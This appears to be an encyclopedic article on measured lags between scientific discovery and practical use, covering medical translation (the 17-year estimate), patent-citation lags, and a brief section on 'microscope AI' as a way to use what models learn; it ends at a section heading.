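# Lags between scientific discovery and practical application

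## Lags, their stages, and two ways to use what an AI model has learned

A lag between scientific discovery and practical application is the time between learning something and putting it to use. Economists and health researchers have measured such lags for drugs, screening programmes, factory products and public health rules, and their estimates range from a few months to more than two centuries. The estimates vary partly because some discoveries are harder to turn into products than others, but a good deal of the variation comes from what each researcher chose to measure.

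The length of a lag affects what research is worth. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on lags in health research and gave the example of British research on heart disease, where the health gains gave a return of about 9 per cent a year on an assumed lag of 17 years. The return was 13 per cent with a lag of 10 years and 6 per cent with a lag of 25. Morris and colleagues also warned against treating every delay as waste, because some of the time is needed to make sure that a treatment is safe and works.

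### Start events and end events

The length of a lag depends on which events are chosen as its start and end. In *How long does biomedical research take?*, a British team traced the schizophrenia drug olanzapine and several other health interventions from early research to use in the United Kingdom. The team counted 28 years from the early research on olanzapine to its recommendation by NICE, the body that writes treatment guidelines for the English health service. The figure is 20 years if the count starts at "discovery", which the team defined as the moment when researchers settle on a clear intervention to test. For a drug, that is usually when it is first synthesized.

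The choice of end event matters just as much. The 20-year lag runs to widespread use. The lag is 11 years if it ends when the first phase III trial begins (the large comparative trial that usually comes last before approval), and 16 if it ends at the first review of the research. So 11, 16, 20 and 28 years are all correct lags for the same drug, depending on the start and end events. The choice can matter even more for public health rules. Counting from the first evidence that linked smoking to ill health, Britain took 26 years to ban tobacco advertising on television and 54 to ban it widely.

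In large samples, the measured lag also depends on the starting point. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, studied 138 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2010 to 2014. The median time from the first clinical trial to approval was 8 years. They also counted the papers on each drug's target, the molecule in the body on which the drug acts, and estimated when that literature began to grow exponentially. For the 102 drugs where they could fit such a curve, the median time from that date to approval was 36 years.

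Whether the take-off of a literature counts as a discovery is debatable. The calculated take-off date for ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, is 1976, years before geneticists found the protein it targets. Other researchers measured from the publication that first described a drug's target or lead compound, and found a median lag of 22 years for a partly overlapping set of drugs. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer* gives an average of 41 years from the take-off of the relevant science to approval for cancer drugs approved between 1990 and 2006, compared with earlier figures of 6.2 years for the trials alone and 7 years for trials and regulatory review together.

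### The stages, and why they do not queue

Most accounts of the way from discovery to use pass through roughly these stages:

- discovery, when someone first finds the effect, the compound or the method
- publication, when other people can read about it
- patenting, when an inventor claims the exclusive right to exploit it
- development, when engineers or chemists make it work reliably outside the laboratory
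- testing, which in medicine mostly means clinical trials
- approval, by a regulator or whoever else has the power to say no
- adoption, when a first firm, hospital or worker uses it, and then diffusion, its spread among everyone else who could

Medical researchers have their own numbering for the stages. *Bridging the gap*, a review of treatments for spinal cord injury, uses five: T0 is basic research, T1 is the first trials in humans, T2 is trials of whether patients benefit, T3 is the move into general practice, and T4 is the move into whole populations.

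Stages can overlap or repeat, although any such list makes them look sequential. Morris and colleagues, who drew a linear model themselves, conceded that the real process is messy and iterative. In British research on screening for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, the early cohort study began in 1984 and reported in 1991, but the first large randomised trial started in 1989. Chemists continued discovery work on olanzapine after several human studies. Amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, entered the guidelines as a third-line treatment and became a first choice only after further trials.

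Sometimes policy or practice comes before the evidence. British policymakers endorsed early intervention in schizophrenia, a way of organising care, before anyone had published a review of the research. For 25 years, American doctors widely gave lidocaine to prevent complications after heart attacks without evidence that it worked.

Stage lengths add up to the total only if each stage begins where the last one ends. The olanzapine figures therefore measure each stage from its own start to the start of the next, so the aneurysm cohort study counts for five years, not seven. A total that adds up stages from different studies may be wrong if it lacks a similar adjustment.

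### How the measurements go wrong

A researcher can trace a lag backward or forward. Going backward, she starts from a success, such as an approved drug or a clinical guideline, and follows citations and patents to its origins. Successes are easy to find, but she has to decide which ancestor counts as the origin, and the records go back only so far. Morris and colleagues suspected that this limits how long a lag anyone can find, and that it may help explain why several studies of different things all arrived at seventeen years. In one backward study, which started from papers with over a thousand citations, the middle half of the lags from first description to first use ran from 0 to 221 years, so their average is not very informative.

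A researcher working forward starts with a set of discoveries or trials and waits to see which are put into practice. This method includes the failures, but it is slow and expensive, and most published lags come from other kinds of studies.

McNamee and colleagues included only drugs that won approval, and wrote that they did not know how many had failed. Their figure of 36 years therefore measures only how long successful drugs took. Someone with a new discovery wants to know how long it will take to reach approval and whether it will get there at all, and for that the failed drugs matter as much as the approved ones.

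Forward studies also have a problem, because they end before some cases are resolved. In 1992, Australian researchers checked which of the research projects approved by a hospital ethics committee between 1979 and 1981 had been published. The upper end of the range for time to publication was 5.7 years for projects with positive results. For those with negative or inconclusive results it was infinity, because too many were still unpublished when the study ended.

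A hypothetical example shows how discoveries not yet in use affect an average. Suppose seven discoveries made in the same year reach use after 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 20 and 41 years. The mean lag is 13 years, and the median, or middle value, is 7. A researcher who stops after 15 years sees only five of the seven in use, and their mean lag is 6 years. If she records the other two as "longer than 15 years", she can still find the correct median, because the middle discovery is already in use, but she cannot calculate the mean.

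Lags usually have a long tail of slow cases like the last two, which pulls the mean above the median. In the sample of FDA approvals, the time from first trial to approval had a median of 8 years, a mean of 9.4 and a range from 4 to 20. That difference is modest, but it can be much larger elsewhere, so it matters whether a paper reports the mean or the median. Researchers have been careless about this. Morris and colleagues found a French study that gave mean times to publication and a later review that repeated them as medians, and neither gave the distribution.

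### Microscope AI

Machine learning has added a case that older studies of lags did not have to consider, because a computer model may pick up a regularity in its data before any person knows of it. A predictive model is a program that adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until it is good at guessing, for example, which word comes next in a text. Nobody writes the rules it ends up with or can simply read them off the numbers. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers do.

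Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes microscope AI, a proposal to use this field as a source of knowledge about the world. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of what people can.) At the time, Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. The proposal is to train a predictive model on a lot of data, inspect it to find out what it has learned, and use that knowledge to decide what to do. Hubinger allowed that the last step could be automated, but in his later account people make the decisions.

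His example is Google Translate. Someone who types in a sentence gets a translation back but learns almost nothing about either language. Yet the system must hold a great deal of linguistic knowledge in some form to be able to translate. A microscope would be an interface to that knowledge. Its user might learn a grammatical pattern that she could state, teach and apply to sentences the system never processed.

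The post is Hubinger's reading of Olah, who commented that it described his views pretty accurately. Olah credited the name to Nick Cammarata and much of the thinking to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen. Another commenter pointed out that a microscope differs from a question-answering system in how people use the model after training it. One trained model can therefore serve both purposes, so the lags for both can be measured from the same day.

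The motive for the proposal was safety. Olah thought that researchers had accepted too readily that they must build agents, AI systems that act in the world by themselves, whereas a microscope takes no actions. According to Hubinger, Olah generally agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive with agents, and he placed most of his hope in other uses of interpretability, especially checking models for faults before release. He still thought that a research community that cared more about understanding its models might adopt microscopes, and that a group of developers with a long lead over its rivals might be able to use them for a while.

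Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, split the doubt into two questions. The first is whether people can get the knowledge out of a model at a reasonable cost, which he thought would depend on how good the tools became. The second, which he called perhaps the biggest question mark over the proposal, is whether better human understanding, without AI agents, is enough for the economic uses that people would otherwise want advanced AI for.

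He replied that it depends on the use. Microscope AI will not steer a robot's hand or help with masses of small decisions, where hiring a person for each one would cost too much. It might do well where the decisions are few and important, such as in running a company or doing AI research. There, employing a person costs little compared with what is at stake, and some customers may even pay extra to deal with a person. What people learn from microscope AI could also help them safely build other systems for the jobs it cannot do.

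These arguments all date from 2020 or earlier, and they deal with cost much more than with time. A company can afford one well-informed executive and still lose to a rival who acts a year sooner. The idea has lasted longer than the debate, though. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes using its techniques on Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, to extract concepts that biologists may not have.

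### The human route and the direct route

Researchers can use what a model has learned in two ways. On the human route, they extract an insight from the model, understand it, check it, and act on it. On the direct route, they use the model's output, or let the model act, without first finding out how it reached its result. Suppose a model predicts that a certain molecule will block a certain protein. On the direct route, chemists make the molecule and test it. On the human route, they first work out what the model has learned about such molecules, and perhaps design a better one.

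Medicine has long used both. Of the 138 drugs in McNamee and colleagues' sample, 34 came from screening compounds for a useful effect without reference to any particular target. Patients take 17 of those 34 even though the literature still does not establish their targets.

Both routes must pass through some of the same stages, such as clinical trials, approval and adoption, which together take time *s*. The human route also needs time *e* to extract an insight and time *u* for people to understand and check it, while the direct route needs time *v* for any checking of the raw output. The human route therefore takes *e* + *u* + *s* and the direct route takes *v* + *s*, so the human route takes *e* + *u* − *v* longer.

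That formula assumes the stages run one after another and that *s* is the same on both routes, and either assumption can fail. Chemists can start testing a molecule while their colleagues are still trying to understand the model, in which case that work adds little or no delay. Understanding might also shorten the later stages. McNamee and colleagues found that drugs spent an average of 8.5 years in trials when the trials began after research on the target had matured, and 11.5 years when they began before. If understanding caused that difference, extraction could take up to three years without lengthening the total lag. But the comparison covers only approved drugs, uses the maturity of a literature as a rough proxy for understanding, and cannot establish causation.

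The direct route may also be unavailable. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has written that many high-stakes financial and safety-critical applications do not use AI systems at all, because nobody can fully set the limits on an opaque system's behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. Where that holds, the direct route has no lag to compare with, just as an unpublished trial has no time to publication.

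The number of years the human route adds depends on *e*, *u* and *v*, and how much those years matter depends on *s*. If a drug faces eight years of trials and approval on either route, a year spent understanding the model makes the wait about an eighth longer. For a software company that could use the model's output the same afternoon, that year is nearly the whole lag.

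## The seventeen-year estimate in medicine

The most widely quoted lag in medicine is 17 years, the average time that research evidence supposedly takes to reach clinical practice. The number comes from Balas and Boren's *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000), a short review that estimated how long a trial result takes to change what doctors do. Other writers soon cited the estimate less precisely. *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), an American report on the quality of health care published by the National Academies Press, cited the review for a lag of "about 15 to 20 years" between the discovery of a better treatment and its use in routine care, although Balas and Boren had not started their count at discovery.

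Researchers still cite the seventeen-year estimate often. In *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) found that 2,237 papers in the PubMed database had cited Balas and Boren by April 2025. Among 135 of the most recent, 77 cited the review for the 17-year gap, and another 28 cited it to show that implementation takes too long.

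Two later studies also arrived at 17, which makes the number look better established than it is, because they timed different things.

### Where the number comes from

Jonathan Grant and colleagues (2003) studied five advances in the care of newborn babies. They followed citations backward through four "generations" of papers, from recent research to the papers it cited, then to the papers those cited, and so on. Morris and colleagues report that the four generations spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant, which helps premature babies breathe, and 21 years for feeding through a vein. The span was 17 years for each of the other three advances. This lag runs from one publication to another, and its length depends on the decision to stop at four generations.

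Wratschko (2009), writing about the pharmaceutical industry, took the estimate from an earlier literature review. It covers the time from a drug's discovery to its sale, which ranges from 10 to 17 years with a mean of 12. Seventeen years is therefore the longest lag in the range, not the average.

Balas and Boren's 17 years is the sum of several stages, from when researchers submit a finished study to a journal until doctors use the result in half of the cases where they should. The other two 17-year figures are a typical span between papers and an upper limit on drug development. The three periods overlap only in part, so the matching figures do not confirm one another.

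### Balas and Boren's sum

Balas and Boren began with nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and foot care for people with diabetes. For each one they found a landmark trial and a later figure for the share of American patients who received the procedure, then divided that share by the number of years since the trial. Cholesterol screening had reached 65 per cent about 11 years after its trial, or 5.9 percentage points a year. Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks had reached only 20 per cent after 18 years, or 1.1 points a year. The average over all nine was 3.2 points a year, and at that rate a procedure would take 15.6 years to go from no use to 50 per cent.

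They then split the 15.6 years in two. Earlier studies suggested that evidence needs at least 6.3 years to get into reviews and textbooks, and subtracting this from 15.6 left 9.3 years for doctors to act on what the reviews and textbooks recommended. The total of 17 therefore has three parts:

- a little over a year from submitting a paper to publishing it
- 6.3 years from publication to reviews and textbooks
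- 9.3 years from reviews and textbooks to use in half of the cases

Nearly all of this comes after publication. A treatment would face most of these delays however its discoverers had found it.

The 15.6 years is the weakest part of the estimate because it assumes that use starts at zero on the day the trial appears and then rises in a straight line. It also depends on the 50 per cent threshold, and Balas and Boren asked whether half was good enough to count as success. At the same rate, a procedure would reach 25 per cent in about 8 years and 80 per cent in 25. Only four of the nine procedures had passed 50 per cent when they wrote, so the dates for the other five are projections.

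The nine procedures behind the average also spread at very different speeds. If each rate of use is dated by the source that Balas and Boren cite for it, the time needed to reach 50 per cent use ranges from about 8 years for cholesterol screening to 45 for clot-dissolving drugs, with a mean of about 20. The same dating reproduces their average increase of 3.2 percentage points a year. Balas and Boren got 15.6 years because they averaged the nine speeds before converting them to a time, which gives the fast procedures more influence.

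Morris and colleagues criticised a different step. The 6.3-year figure comes mainly from a study of heart attack treatments by Antman and colleagues (1992), which found that expert recommendations followed the publication of trials by 6 to 13 years. Balas and Boren used the lower end of that range. Using the whole range, Morris and colleagues estimated a total of 17 to 23 years.

That correction probably goes too far. Balas and Boren got the 9.3 years by subtracting the time to reach textbooks from 15.6 years, so if evidence takes longer to reach textbooks, the last stage gets shorter and the total stays the same. The upper figure of 23 years follows only if the 9.3 years were measured independently, and they were not. Morris and colleagues were right that the 6.3 years are uncertain, but the total depends much more on the nine procedures and the 50 per cent threshold.

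### What else researchers have timed

Very few researchers have followed a result all the way into practice. Of the 23 papers that Morris and colleagues reviewed, only Balas and Boren's has implementation as its end event. Most of the others stop at a publication, a guideline or the approval of a drug, because those events leave dated records. Few of the estimates can be compared with one another, as these six from the review show:

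| Subject | Start event | End event | Typical lag (years) | Range (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS trials | Registration of the trial | Publication | 5.5 (median) | 3.9 to 7 (middle half) |
| Heart attack treatments | Publication of a trial | Expert recommendation | Not given | 6 to 13 |
| Research behind British guidelines | Publication | Guideline | 8 (median) | 0 to 49 |
| Drugs in general | Discovery of the drug | Sale | 12 (mean) | 10 to 17 |
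| Drugs with detailed histories | Research that made the drug possible | Sale | 28 (mean) | 11 to 67 |
| Interventions in highly cited papers | First description | Highly cited paper | 24 (median) | 14 to 44 (middle half) |

The two drug rows that end at sale differ by 16 years in their typical lag, mostly because one starts with the drug and the other with the science behind it. The last row comes from Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008), the backward study in which lags to first use varied by more than two centuries. In that study, the middle half of the lags from first description to first use in humans ran from 0 to 28 years. The row's median lag of 24 years is measured to a famous paper about the intervention, so it is often a poor guide to when anyone first used it.

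A guideline is also an imperfect end event. The measured lag is too short if doctors ignore the guideline for years, and too long if they adopted the treatment long before it appeared.

Adding up stages from different papers can give the wrong total, because the medians of separate stages need not add up to the median of the whole. In the AIDS trials that Ioannidis (1998) studied, the median time was 2.6 years from registration to the end of the trial, 1.4 years from there to submission and 0.8 years from submission to publication. These add up to 4.8 years, but the median time from registration to publication was 5.5 years. Morris and colleagues complained that many published averages combine a figure for one stage in one field with figures for other stages from elsewhere, so a poor early estimate affects every later figure built on it.

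Their suggestion that 17 recurs partly because limited records cap the estimates could apply to Grant's chains of citations. It does not explain Balas and Boren's number, which comes from trials with known dates and later surveys of use, or Wratschko's, which is the top of a range. Other researchers in the same review found longer lags, including 67 years for one drug and 306 years for the electrocardiogram. Coincidence explains the three estimates of 17 years at least as well.

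### Following single treatments from start to finish

Researchers can also follow one treatment at a time instead of averaging across papers. Stephen Hanney and colleagues did this in *How long does biomedical research take?*, the British study that traced olanzapine. They chose seven cases from heart disease and mental health, including two drugs, a screening programme, cognitive behavioural therapy (a talking treatment) and measures against smoking.

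They started from an existing model that breaks the path from research to practice into dated events, such as the first study in humans or a patent application. They first listed nearly 200 possible events, but dating them all would have taken too much time and money, so they cut the list to 11, favouring events with a clear date in sources they could get. They arranged the events on parallel, overlapping tracks for discovery, human research, policy and clinical practice. For each case they then measured the lag from discovery, defined as it had been for olanzapine, to widespread use in Britain.

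The table gives their results in years and combines the separate phases of human trials. Smoking appears three times because they measured the lag from two discoveries and to different bans.

| Intervention | Discovery to first human research | Human research to first review | First review to first policy statement | Policy statement to implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine (blood pressure drug) | 3 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
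| Olanzapine (schizophrenia drug) | 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Screening for abdominal aortic aneurysm | 0 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 26 |
| Passive smoking, to widespread bans | 14 | 5 | 19 | 1 | 39 |
| Smoking, to ban on television advertising | 12 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 26 |
| Smoking, to wide advertising ban | 12 | 6 | 30 | 6 | 54 |
| CBT for depression | 15 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 49 |
| CBT for schizophrenia | 17 | 23 | 0 | 8 | 48 |
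| Early intervention in schizophrenia | 6 | None before use | 7 (from human research) | 5 | 18 |

All of the totals are longer than 17 years. This does not contradict the older estimates, because Hanney and colleagues started from an earlier point than Balas and Boren did and followed whole histories. The more useful result is that the slowest stage varied from case to case. Research took most of the time for the two drugs and for aneurysm screening. For the passive-smoking bans and the wide ban on tobacco advertising, the longest wait came after the first reviews of the evidence, when the decision was up to policymakers.

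CBT for depression took ten years to go from the first policy statement to implementation, and CBT for schizophrenia took eight. The health service did not have enough trained therapists, and Britain later paid to train more of them. Both drugs went from policy statement to use in less than a year.

Commercial pressure also helped the drugs. After olanzapine's large trials succeeded, its maker sought worldwide approval as fast as it could. Amlodipine benefited from a large trial that the organisers stopped early because more patients were dying in the comparison group. The researchers published quickly, and NICE brought forward its next guideline revision in expectation of the results.

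Hanney and colleagues were cautious about these findings. Some of the dates are estimates, seven cases are too few for general rules, and the count stops at implementation, before anyone has measured an improvement in health. All seven interventions eventually reached patients, so the study, like other work that starts from successes, leaves out those that never did. Some of the delays also reflect conditions at the time. NICE did not exist until 1999, so evidence that was ready before then had no such body to turn it into national guidance.

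### Estimates since 2020

A newer estimate comes from cancer control. *So what?*, a paper on the impact of implementation science, reports that Khan and colleagues measured the time from publication to implementation for five practices: mammography, doctors' advice to stop smoking, colorectal cancer screening, vaccination against HPV (the virus that causes most cervical cancer), and HPV testing alongside the usual smear. The lags averaged 15 years, ranging from 13 for the smoking advice to 21 for mammography.

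The estimates of 17 and 15 years cover different practices and use different methods, so they do not show that the lag has fallen. The results differ even for mammography, which both studies include. In Balas and Boren's data, its use was rising by 4.7 percentage points a year, which would bring it to 50 per cent in about 11 years, whereas Khan and colleagues found a lag of 21 years.

Thomson and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using the 17-year figure because a lag calculated in 2000 may not describe the present. Medicine then had no social media to spread results and few organisations whose job was to help hospitals adopt them. This is a fair objection to quoting the number as current, but they offer no new measurement, and better communication does not guarantee faster adoption. Balas and Boren noted that trial results seemed to reach practice little faster than in the nineteenth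 century, despite many new journals and databases.

In April 2026, Alper, Dehnbostel and colleagues published a plan, *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?*, to trace 159 articles on trials of drugs that treat anaemia in people with chronic kidney disease. They will record when each result first became public, including as a preprint or in a trial registry, and when a systematic recommendation for practice first used it. They wrote that nobody knows whether the 17-year estimate, or any other, still holds now that the internet has changed how doctors find evidence.

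The study by Alper and colleagues will not settle the question in its title. It tracks research only as far as a recommendation, and in Balas and Boren's account more than half of the 17 years comes after that. It also includes only articles known to have informed a guideline, 159 in all, so it misses results that never got that far. They acknowledge both limits and present the project as a test of a method that others could apply elsewhere. They belong to or work with a foundation that wants to speed up the use of evidence, and they intend to use the method to judge whether the foundation's efforts are working.

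### Why the length matters

A longer lag makes medical research worth less, as British heart disease research showed. Every pound of public and charitable money spent on that research produced benefits equivalent to 39 pence a year for ever. Of this, 30 pence came from gains to the wider economy and 9 pence from better health. The health gains amount to a 9 per cent return, assuming a lag of 17 years.

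A shorter lag raises the return on research because of compound interest. Suppose a pound spent on research produces a single health gain worth £4.33. If the gain arrives after 17 years, the return is 9 per cent a year. If it takes 25 years, the return is 6 per cent, and if it takes 10, nearly 16 per cent. The study itself valued benefits spread over many years, so its return for a 10-year lag is lower, at 13 per cent.

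The assumed 17 years was an estimate. The researchers found an average of 13 years between the publication of heart research and the guidelines that cited it, then added time for the steps from funding to publication and drew on other studies. Later work on other diseases used much the same method. *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* found that the 4,407 papers cited in 22 cancer guidelines had a mean age of 8 years. The researchers added about 7 years for the time before publication and after the recommendation, for a total of 15. They also tried 10 and 20 years, and said they had picked those limits arbitrarily.

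*Estimating the returns to United Kingdom publicly funded musculoskeletal disease research* reports a mean age of 9 years for the cited papers. It adds 3 years for the time from funding to publication and 4 for the time from recommendation to better health, giving 16. The added 7 years, which both teams estimated separately from their counts of cited papers, make up almost half of each total based on the mean. If the teams had used the median age of the papers, the totals would have been 13 years for cancer and 14 for musculoskeletal disease. The estimates leave out papers that no guideline cited.

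### Delays worth keeping

These calculations change the lag but keep the health benefit the same. In practice, cutting the lag may reduce the benefit if it means less testing. For example, screening older men for aneurysms finds some that would never have burst, and some of the men with these aneurysms have a serious operation they did not need. Only a large trial could establish whether screening did more good than harm, so much of the 20 years between the first human research and the first review was well spent.

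Early results can also change. One study in the 2011 review compared conference abstracts on cancer drugs with the full papers, which came out about nine months later on average. The results had changed in all three cases that the researchers could compare. Thomson and colleagues point to ivermectin, which some doctors gave to COVID-19 patients without good evidence that it worked.

Delay can also be useful after the evidence has been gathered. Thomson and colleagues note that hospitals may need time to adapt a new practice, find people to champion it and win patients' trust. They expect quick adoption to work best when the risk is low, the evidence is strong and the organisation is ready. But they say researchers have only recently begun to study how fast implementation ought to be, so there is no standard for judging whether 17 years is too long.

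Hanney and colleagues proposed calling the whole period "time elapsed" and keeping "time lag" for delays that serve no purpose. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because many delays are queues in which a promising treatment waits for research money or a regulator's attention while others go first. The wait for a successful treatment looks wasteful in hindsight, but at the time nobody could be sure that it deserved to go ahead of the rest. NICE could hurry its guideline for amlodipine, but it would probably need more staff and money to do the same for many other treatments.

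## From scientific paper to patent to product

Researchers can date the steps in medical innovation from trials, approvals and guidelines. For most other inventions, the best dated record is the patent. Applicants in the United States must disclose earlier work that bears on their invention, known as prior art, and the patent examiner can add more. Much of this prior art is older patents, but some is scientific papers. The time between a paper and a patent that cites it is therefore one measure of the lag from science to invention.

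This lag covers only part of the path from research to use. *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations* (Perrons, Jaffe and Le, 2020) splits innovation into three overlapping processes: producing knowledge, turning it into a working technology, and making that technology fit for the market. Patent citations date only the middle process, so they leave out the years of research before a paper appears and the years between an invention and a product people can buy.

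### Citation distance

Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017), in *The Dual Frontier*, joined 4.8 million US patents and 32 million scientific papers into one citation network. They defined a paper's distance as the smallest number of citations connecting it to a later patent, and a patent's distance as the smallest number connecting it to an earlier paper. A paper that a patent cites directly is at distance 1. A paper that no patent cites is at distance 2 if a distance-1 paper cites it. Likewise, a patent that cites no papers is at distance 2 if it cites a patent that does.

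*The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (Ramberg, 2017) illustrates citation distance with a heat-loving microbe from Yellowstone, whose heat-resistant enzyme helped scientists develop the tools to clone genes. Biologists described the microbe in 1969, and another team isolated the enzyme in 1976. If a biotechnology patent cites the enzyme paper, and the enzyme paper cites the description of the microbe, then the description is at distance 2 from the patent, even though the biologists who wrote it had no product in mind.

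Patent applications that directly cited a paper (distance 1) came an average of 6.66 years after it. At distance 6, the average delay was 19.62 years for papers and 22.70 for patents. Each extra citation therefore added about 2.6 years on the paper side and 3.2 on the patent side, much less than the step from paper to patent. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006) found similar lags using another method. The most common lag was about three years for scientific citations between American universities, and 3.3 years in science and 4.8 in technology for citations between companies.

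The data only partly support Jones's statement to Ramberg that science pays off within a couple of decades, not after 50 or 100 years. They cover papers from 1945 to 2013 and patents from 1976 to 2015, so a paper from 1990 had at most 25 years to reach a patent, and only papers from 1965 or earlier could show a link that took 50 years. A patent application is also only an early sign of a payoff, since the invention may never be made.

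The most quoted result is that 80 per cent of papers with at least one citation connect to a later patent through a chain of citations, and 61 per cent of patents connect back to a paper. Direct links are far rarer, as patents directly cited only 1.41 million of the 32 million papers, or 4.4 per cent (Ke 2018, *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*). The other connections pass through intermediate documents, and a long chain is weak evidence that the invention needed the paper at its far end. Scientists cite papers for many reasons, and most of the literature may be reachable within five or six steps.

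Fields differ mainly in their distance from patents. Patents in computer science, nanotechnology and biomaterials were the most likely to cite papers, while those on locks or envelopes were the least likely. Among the sciences, mathematics had the fewest direct citations from patents, although many mathematical papers connect to patents through work in other fields. The wait in mathematics is therefore likely to be closer to the twenty years at distance 6 than to the seven at distance 1. However, other studies of computer science have found that a short distance does not guarantee a short wait.

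### Why the measured lags disagree

Several teams have measured the time between a paper and the patents that cite it directly. Ke matched about 919,000 biomedical papers to US patents issued from 1976 to 2013. In *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023), Cao, Lu and colleagues traced 70,000 patent citations to papers from four human-computer interaction conferences and also measured the lag in three other branches of computer science. Perrons and colleagues compared patents for "clean" energy with those for "dirty" energy (fossil fuels). The European Research Council, which funds basic research, examined 6,671 of its own projects, according to Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023).

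| Research | What the figure measures | Lag (years) | End event |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sciences, distance 1 | Mean | 6.66 | Application |
| Biomedical papers | Median time to the year with most patent citations | 8 | Issue |
| Human-computer interaction | Mean | 10.5 | Issue or application |
| Computer vision | Average | 10 | Issue or application |
| Language processing | Average | 13 | Issue or application |
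| Artificial intelligence | Average | 17 | Issue or application |
| Clean energy, latest decade | Mean | About 8 | Application |
| Dirty energy, latest decade | Mean | About 11 | Application |
| European Research Council projects | Mean | 3.7 | Application |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because it can be measured to the date a patent is filed or the date it is issued. Patent offices often take several years to examine an application, so the lag to issue is longer. One Apple patent on touch-screen interfaces cites a 1985 paper on multi-touch tablets. Apple applied for the patent in 2005 and received it in 2012, so the lag is 20 years to filing or 27 years to issue. Cao and colleagues say in one sentence that they measure to the issue date and in the next that they measure to the filing date, so their figure of 10.5 years could be off by the length of an examination.

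The 3.7 years for European projects is short largely because the research was young. The council funded the projects between 2007 and 2016, and a paper from 2015 cannot yet have been cited by a patent 20 years after publication. Cao and colleagues found that, in their own field, papers cited by patents received their first such citation after 7.48 years on average. The average was 10.4 years for those published before 2000, which had had longer to attract a citation.

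Researchers also have to decide how to weight patents that cite many papers. Suppose one patent cites a single paper that is 2 years old, and another cites nine papers that are each 12 years old. The mean lag is 11 years if every citation counts equally and 7 years if every patent does. Perrons and colleagues call the first method "plutocratic" and the second "democratic". Their published lags use the plutocratic method, which gives more weight to recent patents because those tend to cite more papers.

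The age of the cited papers also depends on who added the reference. In human-computer interaction, papers that applicants listed were 11.8 years old on average, and those that examiners added were 6 years old. Both choices are reasonable, because an examiner looks for anything that might make the invention unoriginal, while an applicant may list the field's classic work.

### Are the lags getting longer?

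The lag in clean energy rose from about 5 years in the 1980s to about 8 in the last decade of the data, which end in 2015. In human-computer interaction, the median rose from about 5 years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 in 2014. Cao and colleagues compare this with a rise across all of science from about 8 years in the 1990s to about 15 in 2018, which they credit to Marx and Fuegi's *Reliance on Science by Inventors* (2020), whose collection of citations they used.

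Part of the increase in lag for human-computer interaction comes from the study's method. The papers in the study begin in 1980, so a patent issued in 1989 could cite papers up to nine years old, while one issued in 2014 could cite papers up to 34 years old. The measured lag would have grown even if inventors' citation habits had not changed. The same effect may also explain why UbiComp, the youngest of the four conferences, had lags about three years shorter than the others, though Cao and colleagues suggest that its practical systems spread faster. The oldest artificial intelligence conference in their comparison began in 1969, which probably accounts for some of the 17-year lag in that field.

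The rise across all of science needs another explanation, because those data include papers from as far back as 1800. Perrons and colleagues think that searchable archives, which make old papers easier to find, explain some of the growth in citations. But citing more old papers would not change the age of the newest paper an inventor cites, and in human-computer interaction that age rose from under 5 years to around 10 by 2011. Cao and colleagues leave the cause open. A real slowdown is possible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the raw figures suggest.

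Academic interest in a paper has often peaked by the time companies draw on it. Papers in human-computer interaction received the most academic citations 5.7 years after publication on average, nearly two years before their first patent citation. Ke found a wider gap in biomedicine, where yearly citations from other papers peaked after a median of 4 years and those from patents after 8.

Inventors were much quicker to use their own research than other people's. By 2018 the lag for patents that cited a paper by one of their inventors was below 6.3 years, against more than 14.6 for other patents. The difference of eight years is some of the best evidence on how long it takes people to find and absorb an insight that somebody else already has. It probably overestimates that time, because inventors often patent and publish results from the same project, and they can't cite papers of their own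 from before their careers began but can cite other people's papers of any age.

### What patent citations miss and wrongly include

Patent citations serve legal purposes and are an incomplete record of where an idea came from. In surveys of inventors, between 30 and 65 per cent of the patents that drew on scientific research cited no scientific papers. A survey of companies by Roach and Cohen (2013) suggested that patent citations capture only about half of what science contributes to innovation. Perrons and colleagues could trace a scientific reference in only about 2.8 per cent of energy patents. Many inventions also have no patent.

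Many researchers trace patents back to science using only the references on a patent's front page, which lawyers and examiners review. Marx and Fuegi also collected the papers that inventors mention in the body of the text. When they repeated two published studies, they found that front-page references alone understate the link between academic science and invention. References in the text also tend to be older, so leaving them out can make the lag look shorter.

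Patents also cite papers that contributed little or nothing to the invention. Callaert and colleagues interviewed 36 inventors, who rated 44 per cent of the scientific references in their patents as important or very important and another 34 per cent as background, leaving about a fifth that were neither. A 1990 paper in Ke's data, on how proteins tolerate changes to their building blocks, has 2,748 citations from patents but only 385 from other papers. Its academic citations peaked one year after publication and its patent citations after 20. Patent lawyers often reuse standard passages and reference lists, which would explain both the number of patent citations and their delay.

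The net effect of these errors is hard to predict. Routine citations to old papers make the average lag too long, and so does missing the fast transfers that happen when a scientist joins a company and brings an idea along without anyone citing a paper. Research that reached inventors through textbooks also goes uncited, and its lag may be among the longest, so leaving it out may make the average too short. Every average also covers only papers that some patent cited. Only 4 per cent of biomedical papers had a patent citation by 2013, so the median lag of eight years describes a successful minority.

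### Mansfield's seven years

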